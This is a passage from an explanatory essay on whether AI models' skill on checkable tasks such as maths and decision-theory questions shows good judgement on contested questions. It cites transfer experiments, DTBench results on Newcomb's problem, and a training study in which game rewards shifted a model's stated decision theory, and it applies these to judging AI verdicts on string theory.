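Some recent experiments directly measure how far skill carries over. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trained copies of a small, 4-billion-parameter language model. Some copies were trained on mathematics problems, and a program rewarded correct answers. Others were trained on open-ended requests, and their replies were scored by a reward model, which is trained to predict which responses people prefer. Each copy was trained on 5,000 prompts.

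| Training | Mathematics | Coding | Open-ended chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, checked by a program | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Open-ended chat, scored by a reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

The first two columns show the percentage of problems solved. The last shows how often an AI judge preferred the model's reply to a standard one, with an adjustment for length.

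Mathematics training improved coding about as much as chat training did, even though the problems involved almost no programming. It also improved chat, but only to about half the level chat training reached. More checkable questions don't seem to close the gap, because a similar model trained on 46 times as many scored only 30.3 on chat.

An earlier experiment found that mathematics training helped chat much less. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025), it lowered one model's score on one chat test from 26.8 to 25.3 and raised it on another from −10.6 to −7.4, while chat training raised the same two scores to 46.7 and 33.2. That model could already hold a conversation reasonably well, whereas the model in Yin and colleagues' experiment started at 4.3, so some of the latter's improvement may have come from learning to answer requests properly.

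Skill may carry over more in larger systems. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) points to DeepSeek-R1, which became very good at creative writing although most of its reinforcement learning was on reasoning tasks. Bowkis and colleagues don't find success at writing reassuring, because people can recognise good writing, so developers can train on it directly. The chat scores are also limited because they measure which reply a judge prefers, so they can't distinguish a system that has become more accurate from one that has become more convincing.

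Carlsmith's three levels raise the separate question of whether practice on easy problems helps with hard ones. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found that training on only easy or only hard problems had limited benefits at other difficulty levels, although some earlier studies had more encouraging results. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), most training methods helped models solve harder versions of a task after practice on easy ones, but the models had more trouble when the same task appeared in a different form.

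That result is a reason for caution when evaluating AI in string theory. Judging the theory is a different kind of task from doing a calculation, not just a more difficult one, so success on level 2 would be much better evidence that an AI can do harder calculations than that it can judge the theory well.

Most of these experiments used models far smaller than the best ones. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) quotes a report on stronger systems by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR found that AI agents had much worse judgement than human experts, while anecdotes suggested they were exceptionally strong on problems where progress is easy to check.

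### Settled questions in a disputed field

Decision theory, the study of rational choice, lets researchers compare a system's skill with its opinions in the same field. Its best-known dispute is about Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor has put $1,000 in one box and either $1 million or nothing in a second, closed box. You can take both boxes or only the closed one, which contains the million only if the predictor expected you to take that box alone.

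Evidential decision theorists judge an action by what it is evidence for. They recommend taking one box because, if the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take one box get $990,000 on average and people who take both get $11,000. Causal decision theorists judge an action by what it causes (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Decision Theory*). They recommend taking both boxes because your choice can't change what is already in the closed box, so taking both always gets you $1,000 more.

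Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues built a set of questions about problems like this, now called DTBench. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, it has 407 questions with objectively correct answers and another 130 that ask for the system's own attitude, such as whether it recommends taking one box. Oesterheld wrote most of the questions, and a second expert checked the answers. Only the 407 questions with correct answers count towards the score, and random guessing would score 40% on them.

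*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) quotes a capability question about whether Alice should wear a sleep mask when she plays a version of Newcomb's problem with see-through boxes. She should if she follows evidential decision theory. If she could see the million, her choice would no longer be evidence about whether it was there, so she would take both boxes. The predictor would expect this and leave the million out. With the mask on, she would take one box and probably get the million. A causal decision theorist can accept this reasoning about Alice and still think she follows the wrong theory.

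Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the decision theory capability questions correctly. But Cooper and colleagues found that even the best models were well below the estimated ceiling at judging contested arguments and at keeping their beliefs and preferences on such topics consistent. On their index, which combines all three skills, Claude Opus 5 scored highest, with 73.6 out of an estimated maximum of about 91. If Opus 5 got full marks on the capability questions, it earned only about 54 of the 71 points realistically available for the other two skills.

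Part of that gap may reflect differences of opinion, because the score for judging arguments measures agreement with human ratings, and Cooper rated nearly all the arguments. Anthropic, whose model leads the index, also collaborated on it.

### Why skill doesn't show that an opinion is right

The forum post *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder* describes a 2024 finding by Oesterheld and colleagues that models with better scores on the capability questions were more likely to recommend taking one box. This correlation alone does not show that understanding decision theory leads to the right answer, or that the right answer is one box.

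The same reasoning gives the opposite answer for people. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports a small lead among philosophers for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and a much larger lead among decision theorists.

| | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| All philosophers who answered (1,071) | 31% | 39% |
| Decision theorists (48) | 21% | 73% |

Skilled models and skilled philosophers favour different answers to Newcomb's problem, so expertise can't be reliably leading both groups to the truth. At least one group's preference must have another explanation. Philosophers who like causal decision theory may be more likely to specialise in decision theory. Models may have picked up their preference from online discussions in which taking one box is popular, or from people who rated their answers during training.

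The forum post also shows that models can make the same correct calculation and still choose differently. In an informal trial, its author asked several models about a version with $1,001 in place of the million. DeepSeek and Grok both calculated an average of about $990 for taking one box and $1,010 for taking both. DeepSeek switched to taking both, but Grok still took one. An examiner who checked only the calculations would have marked both models correct.

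A training experiment gives stronger evidence that a model's opinion can come from its rewards. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, researchers had the model Kimi K2.6 play a game against copies of itself. Each copy gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 points and the other loses 1.

The researchers compared 16 attempts at a time and reinforced those that did better than the group's average. Suppose eight attempts cooperate and eight defect, and each plays all the others:

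- A cooperator averages (7 × 1 − 8 × 1)/15, or about −0.07 points.
- A defector averages (8 × 2 + 7 × 0)/15, or about 1.07 points.

The training therefore reinforces defection, although a group of cooperators would average 1 point and a group of defectors 0. Causal decision theory also recommends defecting, because one copy's choice doesn't affect the other's.

After this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory as the correct theory. On the 130 attitude questions, 24 answers moved from the evidential side to the causal side and 2 moved the other way. Rewards for winning a game can therefore change a model's answer to a philosophical question. The experiment doesn't show how much ordinary training changes a model's opinions, because the researchers simplified the game to make the effect easy to see.

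### What a top score in string theory would show

If an AI system solved every string theory calculation that specialists could give it, physicists could reasonably trust its next calculation of the same kind with only occasional checks. They could use it to look for mistakes in papers, or to work out what the theory implies under given assumptions. They should also take its arguments about the theory seriously, since they would be less likely to contain technical mistakes.

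A top score on these calculations would not show that the system is right about whether string theory describes nature, because the answers, like the curve count, would be the same in a world without strings.

The system's verdict could still be evidence, but its strength would depend on something the score doesn't measure. Imagine a physicist who gives string theory a 50% chance of being right and then learns that the system endorses it. What matters is how likely the system was to do so in each case:

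| Chance of endorsement if string theory is right | Chance if it is wrong | The physicist's new belief |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 50% |
| 80% | 60% | 57% |
| 80% | 20% | 80% |

A system that had simply absorbed the opinions in string theorists' papers would belong in the first row, however well it calculated. To find out which row best fits a system, a tester would need to know how it judges many other disputes that have since been settled.

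The tester could also borrow from the Kimi experiment by training several copies of the system with different rewards unrelated to string theory, then asking each copy for its verdict. Physicists should give the verdicts little weight if they differ. Even if the verdicts agree, the copies might just be repeating views from their shared training data.
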